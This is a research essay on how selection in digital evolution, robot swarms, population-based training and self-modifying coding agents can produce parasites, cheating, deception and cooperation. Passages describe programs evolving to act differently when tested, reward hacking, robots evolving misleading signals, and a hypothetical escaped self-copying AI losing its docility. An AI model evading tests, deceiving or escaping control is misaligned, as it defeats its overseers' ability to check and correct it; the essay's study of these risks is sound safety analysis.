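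### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

Tierra runs on a virtual computer, which is software that imitates a computer with its own simple machine language. Ray gave it room for 60,000 instructions and put in one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. This ancestor finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of memory that size. It then calls a routine that copies it into the block one instruction at a time. The copy gets its own virtual processor and starts copying itself.

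Programs take turns receiving a small slice of processor time. Once memory is 80% full, a procedure Ray calls the reaper deletes programs, generally oldest first, though programs that keep causing errors move up the queue. Copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. A program can't write in another program's block, but it can read and run the code there.

The ancestor's descendants filled the available memory after the system had run about 400,000 instructions, and parasites typically appeared within the first few million. A single mutation can give rise to a parasite by turning the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 instructions and produces a daughter with no copying routine. The daughter cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls the missing routine, the system searches nearby memory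 for a matching marker. If a complete program is within range, the daughter runs that program's copying routine.

The parasite harms hosts by filling memory that their offspring would have used, without damaging the hosts' code. It fills memory quickly because a short program takes less time to copy. When hosts become scarce, parasites can't find a routine to run and cause errors, so the reaper removes them and the hosts recover. Ray's runs also produced a series of further types.

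| Type | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine, while the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Runs the code of hosts, including a resistant one |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Runs its own routine and takes over the processors of parasites that use it |
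| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when it lies next to a similar program |
| Cheat | 27 | Lies between two social programs and captures the processor that one passes to the other |

The hyperparasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyperparasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, which copies the hyperparasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left the memory full of closely related programs. Ray thinks this relatedness allowed the social programs to evolve, although they also benefited from being 24% shorter than the ancestor.

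Tierra supports Müller and colleagues' claim that parasitism and cheating arise under open selection even in very simple systems. But the form they took depended on Ray's decision to let programs run one another's code. Had he barred this, programs would still have competed for memory, but this kind of parasite could not have existed. Parasites also kept the community varied. Ray turned mutation off and started a soup with 20 sizes of host, of which eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

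Open selection can also produce honest cooperation. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes simulated robots that lived on an island and reproduced when they met, with no fitness function. At first they met only by chance. After about five million time steps, their signals began to match their latitude, and they reproduced more. A robot that broadcast a false position would have missed a chance to reproduce, so both sender and receiver gained from a true signal.

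### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote his ancestor by hand, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether self-replicators would arise without a handwritten ancestor. They filled a simulated soup with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their language, only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, such as moving a pointer or copying a byte. The soup has no births, no deaths and no fitness function. In each round, the system joins programs into random pairs, runs each pair as a single program and separates the halves. Code and data share the same string, so running a pair generally changes both halves.

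Self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected a takeover by measuring how well the soup compressed, since thousands of copies of one string compress far better than random bytes.

Few of these takeovers came from replicators that were in the soup by chance at the start. Only 3 of 1,000 soups had a takeover in the first 128 rounds. When the researchers planted a hand-written replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time. If naturally occurring replicators do about as well, only around 1.4% of soups started with one. Takeovers were about as common without mutation, so mutation wasn't essential. Most of the replicators must have formed as programs rewrote themselves and each other.

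A replicator in this soup multiplies by writing itself over its partner. The number of strings is fixed, so every new copy destroys another program, which makes copying a selfish trait from the moment it appears. Lewontin's bacteria, by contrast, could grow into unused broth.

Replicators did not arise in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions, although one that was planted often took over quickly. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. They suspect that both are too long for chance interactions to produce. Copying a large neural network takes vastly more code, so the spontaneous replicators are a poor guide to how large AI systems might begin to copy themselves. But people and some AI systems can write the copying code deliberately.

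### Language models that copy themselves

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, used an AI coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, to write a small language model that reproduces. Its heritable material is a text of 1,791 characters, which Hintze calls the genome. Reproduction works as follows:

1. The environment runs the genome as a Python program, which sets up an untrained language model and a training procedure.
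2. The procedure trains the model to recite the genome in response to the prompt "Let there be life!"
3. The environment gives the trained model that prompt and records the answer, which becomes the offspring's genome.

A parent therefore passes on its text, and each generation learns its weights from scratch. Variation arises because the model picks each character at random from its learned probabilities, so it occasionally picks a wrong one. Over the first three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The errors in the other 17 were all fatal, because nearly any change to the code stops it from working. Hintze then added comments, which Python ignores. In one comment, "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the change.

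To see whether selection could improve such a replicator, Hintze built one that copied itself poorly. The size of its network, its learning rate and other settings depended on 48 lines that could mutate without breaking the program, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 then evolved for 16 generations. Every model had the same amount of computation, which it used first for its own training and then to produce offspring. Models that needed less training could produce more offspring, and accurate copying meant that more of them worked. The share of exact copies rose to 92%, mainly because of two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 lines. One made the network wider, and the other raised the learning rate.

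An earlier population with the same ancestor died out because Hintze had used a different rule for choosing parents. He drew them in proportion to how little they had trained, without counting how many of their offspring worked. A mutant appeared with damaged settings that made it barely train, so the rule strongly favored it, but it couldn't write a working genome. In generation 17 it supplied 99 of the 100 parents, and in generation 18 nothing could reproduce.

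This extinction was a case of reward hacking, since Hintze's rule rewarded speed but not the ability to reproduce. The mutant's advantage also fits the definition of a selfish trait, because it gained copies at the expense of working models, although its line lasted only one more generation. Changing the rule was enough to make the same ancestor's descendants improve. Under both rules, each model ran in a sealed directory with its own budget, so the models could not interfere with one another directly and nothing like Tierra's parasites could develop.

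Hintze also followed single lines of descent to see what happened to parts of the genome that selection ignored. One genome carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce, which the model copied but never used. After 300 steps, the story had shrunk from 2,141 characters to 1,282 and lost its title. Another genome carried 100 questions with answers. The original model answered all of them. After 300 steps, 26 of the question-and-answer lines had mutated, and the model's descendant answered 84.

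A third genome included a table of 64 letters that controlled a simulated paddle, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze selected only for the paddle's score, which rose from about chance to perfect in 107 steps. Meanwhile, one mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and another damaged the code that produced useful variation in the table.

If an AI escaped and copied itself, the docility its developers gave it could decay as Bierce's story did, even if nothing selected against it. The rate of decay would depend on how accurately the AI copied itself. An AI that copied its weights exactly would keep its docility.

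Exact copying would also stop it from evolving, and Hintze found that evolution can produce exact copying by itself. He built models whose output was a program that copied their weights with random changes, and ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Their average score on the block-catching task rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but twelve stopped mutating. In all twelve, an error had turned the instruction for changing the weights into a comment, so every child was identical to its parent. These lines took over because none of their offspring died of new mutations.

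Hintze concludes that evolution in self-copying language models may limit itself. That is plausible where a model's own errors are the only source of variation. But developers and users also fine-tune, merge and edit models, which would restore variation to a line that copied itself perfectly. Hintze thinks the main remaining possibility is a model that copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy, but he did not test one.

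His last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a real but small language model. The parent generated text, and a new network, the child, trained on it. After two billion tokens (word fragments), which took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, the child could reproduce the genome almost perfectly, but its lead over chance on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Hintze estimates that making a single generation of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The estimate is reassuring about hobbyists, but less so about companies with many thousands of faster processors.

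### Outwitting the test

Avida, another system of self-copying programs, falls between Tierra and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm because its programs copy themselves but the experimenter can reward chosen calculations with extra processor time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the computer scientist Charles Ofria's attempt to stop Avida's programs from getting faster.

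Ofria was studying how self-copying programs coped with high mutation rates, and improvements in copying speed would have confused his results. So after each mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test had always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared unable to reproduce, then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

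Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main population. The programs' copying speeds kept rising, because some performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by monitoring programs in the main population and deleting any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

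This is a small demonstration of the claim that imperfect control over reproduction selects for escape from that control. It also shows that programs can evolve to behave differently in tests than elsewhere without understanding what a test is. They needed only an instruction that depended on their inputs. Faster programs did displace slower ones in the main population, but the evasion itself worked against Ofria's test rather than against rival programs.

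In two further cases, each candidate was scored alone. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk or crawl, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because the top of a falling tower moves fast. In the other case, a system called GenProg evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. Scoring each candidate alone would prevent sabotage, but it did not prevent either of these results.

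Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that evolved to play in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. It opened with a move so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed when they expanded their records of the board to include that square. This exploited a flaw in the rules too, but here the score came from beating opponents, so the winning trick damaged them.

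The collection cannot show how often such things happen. Its editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and researchers whose experiments went as planned had no reason to send anything in.

### Robots that signal, mislead and share

Two Swiss researchers, the roboticist Dario Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller, led experiments that varied the conditions for selfishness. In the earliest, reported in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), ten robots shared an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, so a robot couldn't tell them apart from a distance. Each robot could turn on a blue light that the others could see. A robot gained points for time near the food and lost them for time near the poison. Simple neural networks controlled the robots, and simulated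 evolution changed the networks over 500 generations.

The researchers compared colonies of clones with colonies of unrelated robots. They also varied the level of selection, choosing either the best individual robots or the best colonies as parents. Each population had 100 colonies, and Floreano and colleagues report in their supplement that they used 20 separate populations for each of the four combinations.

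| Colony members | Best individuals reproduce | Best colonies reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Useful signals | Useful signals |
| Unrelated robots | Misleading signals | Useful signals |

Some populations of robots evolved to signal food with blue light, and others to signal poison. Signalling food worked better, but populations that signalled poison tended to keep doing so because their members already moved away from blue light. Among unrelated robots that reproduced as individuals, some lit up away from the food and lured others away from it. Those colonies did worse than colonies of robots without lights.

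This result is consistent with the earlier calculation that sabotage fails in random teams whose members compete with a large population, because that saboteur got nothing back, whereas a misleading robot benefited directly. There wasn't room for all ten robots around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so luring others elsewhere left more room to feed. In Hamilton's rule, the cost *c* was negative, so the trait could spread even when relatedness was zero.

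Sara Mitri, Floreano and Keller looked more closely at unrelated robots in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (2009). In the first generations, robots flashed their lights at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the blue light was brightest there, and other robots evolved to follow it. This avoids a problem that *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes, in which neither a signal nor a response to it is useful until the other exists.

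The robots that had found food now faced more competition for it, so selection favoured those that emitted less light. They never became completely dark. As the light became less reliable, other robots followed it less, so a robot gained less by hiding it. Mutations then introduced new flashing about as fast as selection removed it. This is the balance of *μ*/*s* from Frank's result, with *s* shrinking as concealment became more common. Competition thus produced concealment even though the robots could not represent secrets or their rivals' beliefs.

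In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with groups of eight simulated robots. Each group had eight food items, which the robots had to push to a white wall. A robot's genome was a list of 33 numbers, the connection strengths of its neural network. One output of the network determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. Keeping it gave the robot *c* points. Sharing it gave the robot nothing and divided *b* points equally among the other seven.

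The researchers set relatedness by cloning robots. For example, they put one robot in a group with seven clones of another to get a relatedness of about 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five values of *c*/*b*, and evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots under each of the 25 conditions for 500 generations. According to Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*.

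Sharing evolved in every condition where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*. When *r* was smaller, sharing fell almost to zero. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the time, as they had at the start, and populations diverged at random. Small amounts of selfishness or sharing survived even where selection opposed them, because mutation kept producing them.

Many derivations of the rule assume that mutations have small, independent effects, but the robots' mutations often did not. In one condition, 40% of the single mutations tested changed foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in 59% of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. The rule still predicted the outcome, partly because the researchers had designed the scoring so that costs and benefits added up exactly. Waibel and colleagues point out that the effects of helping in nature often depend on what others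 do. The same is likely to be true of AI agents working together on a complicated task.

Similar experiments suggest that the result doesn't depend on an explicit choice between keeping and sharing. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes robots that could push small tokens alone or large ones together. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones for themselves, while related robots cooperated on the large ones even though this lowered their individual scores. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help their partners often. Robots with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by accident, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

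### From small programs to large networks

The robots in the 2007 experiment had the same bodies, lights and food whether they evolved to inform or mislead one another. The differences came from how closely related the robots were and whether individuals or whole colonies reproduced. A developer who evolves large neural networks also has to decide which agents work together and whether to copy individuals or teams. Hamilton's rule doesn't depend on brain size, so these choices should push selection in the same direction as they did in the robots, though how far selection would go is much less certain.

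One reason is the number of generations. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, note that robots needed only a few hundred to evolve cooperation, altruism and sophisticated strategies for hunting and escape. But those generations took little computing. Waibel and colleagues gave each group ten one-minute trials per generation, and ran the experiment in simulation because the trials added up to about 950 years of foraging. Nobody could train a large language model from scratch for hundreds of generations. Prompts, memories and small sets of added weights take far less computing to vary and copy, so they could go through many more generations than the underlying model.

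The robots also started with random networks and had to evolve everything they did, even finding food. A language model has already learned from human text how to mislead people, conceal information and cooperate. Selection wouldn't have to build a deceptive strategy from nothing, and might only need to change how often the model used one. Deception could therefore evolve in language models in fewer generations than the robots needed.

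Random mutation is a bigger obstacle for programs than for robots. Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate errors because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, and Hintze ran into the same problem in Python. A language model that rewrites code can avoid many of these fatal errors because its changes aren't random.

None of these worlds contained people whom the programs could harm, or who could notice and respond to harmful behaviour. Ofria's experiment is a partial exception, because he kept changing his test. The others were closed by design. Ray used a virtual computer partly because he feared that programs evolving on real machines might become viruses that were hard to eradicate, and Hintze gave his models no network access. Hintze doesn't expect large language models to evolve by these methods soon, but he thinks somebody could already breed a tiny replicator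 that exploits a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

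## Experiments with population-based training

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced population-based training in 2017. Unlike the evolved robots, the networks learn mostly by gradient descent, and selection only determines which partly trained networks continue training.

Before engineers train a neural network, they must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of gradient descent moves the connection strengths. A bad choice can waste weeks of computing. Engineers can try many settings at once and discard most of the results, or try them one after another, which takes longer. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

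1. Parallel training. Between 10 and 80 networks start with random connection strengths (weights) and varied settings. Gradient descent trains each one separately.
2. Comparison. After a fixed stretch of training, the program scores a network and compares it with the rest of the population. The score can differ from the error that gradient descent reduces. In the translation experiment, for example, it was a standard measure of translation quality that engineers usually can't optimise directly.
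3. Copying. Under the rule that the researchers came to prefer, a network in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and takes those of a network drawn at random from the top 20%. Under another rule, each network compares itself with one random rival and copies it if the rival is better.
4. Perturbation. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random. For networks that generate images, it used 0.5 or 2. It leaves the copied weights alone.
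5. Gradient descent resumes, and the cycle repeats until training ends. The researchers then keep the best network.

The translation networks trained for 400,000 steps with a comparison every 2,000, which allowed about 200 rounds of selection. On a set of tasks in three-dimensional mazes and arenas, the method raised average performance to 106% of the human level, from 93% when the same number of networks trained with random settings. On four of these tasks, the full method, which copies both weights and settings, scored 68 on average, compared with 58 for ordinary training, 55 for copying only the weights, and 43 for copying only the settings.

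A copied network in this population starts with every skill its parent had at that moment, whereas a child doesn't inherit its mother's French. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that when one agent happened to discover something useful, the whole population soon benefited. A harmful trick could spread just as quickly if it raised the score. But this inheritance also removes the gap that Pope blamed for the mismatch between human values and fitness, because selection here copies or deletes the learned weights themselves.

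### Members that train alone

In the 2017 experiments, each network played its own copy of a game or worked through its own training data. The networks competed for places in the population, since each newly copied network replaced another. But no network could affect a rival's score, so any effort spent on sabotage would have been wasted.

The image generators show that rivalry in training need not come from selection. Each member of that population was a pair of networks whose rivalry came entirely from their training objectives. Gradient descent trained one to produce pictures that the other would mistake for real ones, and trained the other to tell the difference. But the program scored the pair by the quality of its pictures and copied both networks together, so neither could gain copies at its partner's expense.

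A flawed score is still dangerous when members train alone. The usual measure of picture quality relies on an image classifier, so a population selected by that measure may learn to exploit the classifier's flaws instead of making better pictures. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore used one classifier to decide which generators to copy and a different one to report the final results. This precaution is sensible, but it can't catch a flaw that both classifiers share.

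The isolation also depends on what the networks can do. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend that the training programs record every member's score and weights in a shared store that other members' programs can read. The networks themselves produced game moves, translations and pictures, which could not alter a file. An agent that could write to the store could lower a rival's recorded score without ever meeting the rival.

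### Short-sighted learners that influence their future

Isolated learners can still affect their surroundings, and selection can make them do so in ways nobody intended. Suppose an engineer scores a news recommender on how well it predicts which articles people will click. The recommender can raise its score by understanding its readers better, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. A learner that optimizes only the score for its current prediction gains nothing by driving readers away, because the benefit arrives later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether adding population-based training would change that.

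One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. Cooperation was the sign of failure, because it meant the learner was giving up current reward to improve its future conditions.

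Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. With population-based training, large populations often cooperated, and they cooperated more when the program compared their members more often. The reward and each member's learning algorithm were the same in both cases, and only the outer loop of copying differed.

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations for the cooperation. The first is that when several rounds pass between comparisons, a cooperator has time to benefit from its earlier moves and get copied. The second covers populations that cooperated even when the program compared learners after every round. A learner that has settled into cooperating has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so it scores 0, while one that has settled into defecting scores −0.5. The program then copies the cooperator, even though that learner could have scored 0.5 by defecting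 in that round.

Further experiments supported both explanations and showed that a population isn't necessary. The researchers replaced the copying with another outer loop, which adjusted a learner to increase its total reward over several rounds, and this also produced cooperation. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, produced cooperation with no outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that was supposed to be short-sighted kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, because it had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation. Selection is therefore one of several ways to expose such an incentive.

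The other main test was a prediction task. At each step the learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on that step but made the other number easier to predict on the next. Ordinary training kept the guess near zero, but population-based training with large populations often pushed it up.

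The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for the next learner to arrive, which is one of its rivals for a place in the population. Swapping restored nearly normal behaviour in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners that the program compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

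Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulation of the news recommender. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and groups of users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders trained with population-based training learned to predict clicks faster and more accurately than ordinary ones. They also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so some change was bound to happen. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at low accuracy, and more only above 60% accuracy.

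Context swapping did not work in this simulation, which is a serious weakness because the simulation resembles a real product much more than the other tests do. Still, it was a toy with a very small network, and its results don't indicate how large the effect would be in a real recommender. They do show that learners isolated from one another can still influence the people they serve, so an engineer could rule out sabotage completely and still breed a system that makes its users more predictable.

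### Populations that play against one another

Members of a population can directly affect one another's scores when they meet in a game. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that evolution gave humans dispositions such as vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders, and suggest that competitive training could give machines similar dispositions (passage reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Undesirable Dispositions from Competition*). They say this might happen if developers select systems by their performance relative to other agents, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, or if the agents' objectives are directly opposed, as when several agents must fight over a limited resource.

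Population-based training ranks members against one another even when they train alone and can't harm a rival, so selection by relative performance isn't enough by itself to produce competitive behaviour. Opposed objectives can teach such behaviour without any selection, as they did with the image generators. To tell whether selection adds anything, we have to look at what a population copies as well as what its members learn.

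DeepMind's best-known population of this kind learned Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together over about 450,000 games (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). For each game, the program chose four agents of similar skill and randomly divided them into teams of two.

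A win or loss after five minutes gives an agent little information about which of its thousands of moves mattered, and agents that received only this result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged, and let the population evolve the size of each reward. The program regularly picked two agents and estimated from past games how often a pair of copies of one would beat a pair of copies of the other. It used a win probability of 70% as the threshold for copying. The weaker agent took the stronger one's network, settings and internal rewards, and each inherited number then had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%. An agent played at least 1,000 games between changes.

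During training, the relative reward for tagging an opponent doubled, as did the penalty when opponents captured a flag, while the reward for picking up a flag shrank. Selection adjusted how much the agents valued hindering their opponents, but the researchers had chosen the direction of every reward at the start. Every agent began with a positive reward for tagging opponents, and changes of 20% can make a positive number larger or smaller but never negative, so selection did not create that value and could not have removed it.

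The rules of the game explain much of the rest. One team's win is the other's loss, so any method that makes an agent win more will tend to make it better at stopping others from winning. The selection rule favored the same ability because it copied winners. But it also rewarded helping teammates, even though they came from the same population and competed for the same places. Both players on a team shared its result, so an agent that hindered its partner would have lost matches itself.

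One comparison nearly separates the effect of training in a population from the effect of rewarding agents with game points. The researchers trained some agents against copies of themselves and trained others in a population, rewarding both groups with the same standard game points. They then removed the opponents and counted how many flags two copies of an agent could fetch together.

| Training | Flags fetched per match |
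|---|---|
| Against itself, standard points | 9 |
| In a population, standard points | 14 |
| In a population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| In a population, evolved rewards and a better memory design | 37 |
| The same design, trained without opponents | 44 |

Training in a population didn't damage the agents' ability to work together, at least with copies of themselves. The best agents also played well with human partners they had never met. However, fetching flags depends heavily on navigating a maze, so the table measures skill more than willingness to cooperate. Agents in a population also meet more varied partners and undergo selection, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Jaderberg and colleagues didn't test whether agents that had learned to hinder opponents would hinder anyone outside the game.

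The evolved rewards make this experiment more like biological evolution than the 2017 experiments were. An outer process shaped each agent's rewards, and the agent then learned from them for a long time. If the rewards had drifted away from winning, the agents could have pursued the wrong goal very competently. The program kept the agents close to the intended goal by repeatedly checking their results and copying the learned network along with its rewards.

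AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how competitive a population can become without winners replacing losers. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of 12 learning agents that all began by imitating human players. Each then learned by trial and error to win as often as possible against opponents from the league. From time to time, an agent added a copy of itself to the league as a future opponent. After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players, and its main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

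Three of the 12 agents were main agents, one for each of the game's races. The other nine were "exploiters". Three of these played only against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them, while six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing flaws. In a simplified test, adding exploiters raised the main agents' skill rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

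An exploiter that plays only the main agents learns just to beat them. By the definition of competitive behaviour, it is among the most competitive agents in the league. Yet its success doesn't give it successors that go on learning. The researchers keep a copy for other agents to practise against, and they periodically reset the exploiter itself to the original model trained to imitate human play. Its competitiveness therefore comes from its reward and the choice of its opponents, and the designers use it to make another agent stronger.

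These experiments support Hammond and colleagues' warning about opposed objectives, but only for behaviour inside a game. They are much weaker evidence that selection breeds general dispositions such as vengefulness or dishonesty, which Hammond and colleagues themselves say only "could" happen. A test would have to train two groups of agents on the same competitive game, with losers copying winners in only one group, then put both groups in a new situation where they could harm others but did not need to.

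### Evolving a reason to cooperate

A related DeepMind experiment did vary the conditions of selection, in two games where all the players could do well. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues trained populations of 50 agents that played in groups of five. In both games, agents earned a point for each apple they collected.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does best if the others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains by grabbing apples quickly, but the group gets more if everyone holds back. In either game, an agent can also tag another, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the victim loses 50.

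Each agent had a network that chose its actions. Some also had a small "reward network", which calculated an internal reward based on how well all five players had recently been doing and added it to the agent's own points. An agent with a suitable reward network could be rewarded when others collected apples. Evolution changed the reward networks slowly, and the agents learned from the resulting rewards as they played.

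The researchers varied whether each agent had its own reward network or all five players in a game shared one. They also either drew the players at random or grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. An individual reward network was copied more often when its agent collected more points, and a shared one when the whole group did.

| Reward network | Matching | Group's result in Cleanup | Group's result in Harvest |
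|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | About 0 | About 400 |
| One per agent | Random | About 0 | Moderately better |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | Very high | Very high |

A group scores 400 in Harvest when everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. With random matching and individual reward networks, selection mostly produced selfish rewards, as Hamilton's rule predicts. This holds even when every agent in a late population descends from the same ancestor, as happened in the 2017 experiments, because random matching makes partners no more alike than any two members of the population.

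Matching agents by cooperativeness makes partners more alike, so the benefits of an altruistic reward network go mainly to agents with similar networks. Surprisingly, matching did not help without reward networks, even though agents still inherited their parents' learned behaviour. A likely reason is that learning undid selection. An agent that inherited a habit of cleaning would soon learn that it earned more apples by staying in the orchard. In the Price equation, this is a change in transmission that cancels the effect of selection. Evolving the rewards avoids the problem, because learning then reinforces the cooperative habit.

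The measure of cooperativeness for Harvest was crude because it counted any agent that earned less than its group's average as cooperative, whether the agent had held back or was just bad at finding apples. Matching also relies on an honest signal, which the researchers read directly from the game.

Shared reward networks worked without such a signal, and they did as well as a fairness reward that some of the same researchers had earlier designed by hand. This was true even though the program still copied the action networks according to each agent's own points, which by itself favours freeloaders. But sharing the reward networks changed both the similarity of the players and the level of selection, so this experiment can't show how much each contributed. The earlier robot experiments varied the two separately, and either was enough to produce useful signals.

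The two games led to different rewards. In Cleanup, the shared network mostly rewarded agents when other players did well. In Harvest, it evolved two strong components with opposing effects. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in Harvest needed to discourage others from taking too many apples. A designer who wrote one rule for both games might have missed this difference.

Agents in Harvest tagged one another more often with individual reward networks than with the best version of the shared ones. The researchers included tagging so that agents could punish freeloaders, but the scoring could also favor spite. In a population of 50, an agent that tags another loses 1 point and lowers the average score of the other 49 by about 1.02. If copying depended only on an agent's score relative to that average, tagging a random player would give the tagger a very slight advantage, even if it deterred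 nobody. Counting the tags therefore doesn't show which ones were punishment.

Cooperation in these games also depended on accurate information about everyone's rewards. Wang and colleagues gave the reward networks exact data on what each player had earned, and proposed studying noisy signals and deception in later work. An agent that could fake its signals might get the matching program to pair it with cooperators, or falsely signal to its partners that they were helping it.

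## Experiments with evolutionary search over language-model agents

An agent built on a language model consists of the model itself, which is a large neural network, and ordinary code that gives the model instructions, tools and sometimes a memory. Many evolutionary experiments with such agents leave the model unchanged because changing the code takes far fewer resources.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

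In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then tests it.

The first agent consisted of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The program then repeated the following cycle 80 times.

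1. Archive. The program keeps every working agent produced so far. At the start there is only one.
2. Choice of parents. It draws parents at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. Self-modification. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
4. Testing. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. In the main experiment, a child that solved over 40% of these and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140.
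5. Storage. A child that runs and can edit code joins the archive, however low its score. The program discards the rest.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solved half its tasks and has no children, the second solved half and has four children, and the third solved a fifth and has none. Their weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.047, so the program picks them about 77%, 15% and 7% of the time. An agent with a poor score is unlikely to reproduce, but it always has some chance.

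Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix problems in existing software, and in Polyglot, it has to complete programming tasks in several languages. The researchers also ran versions of the method with one part removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
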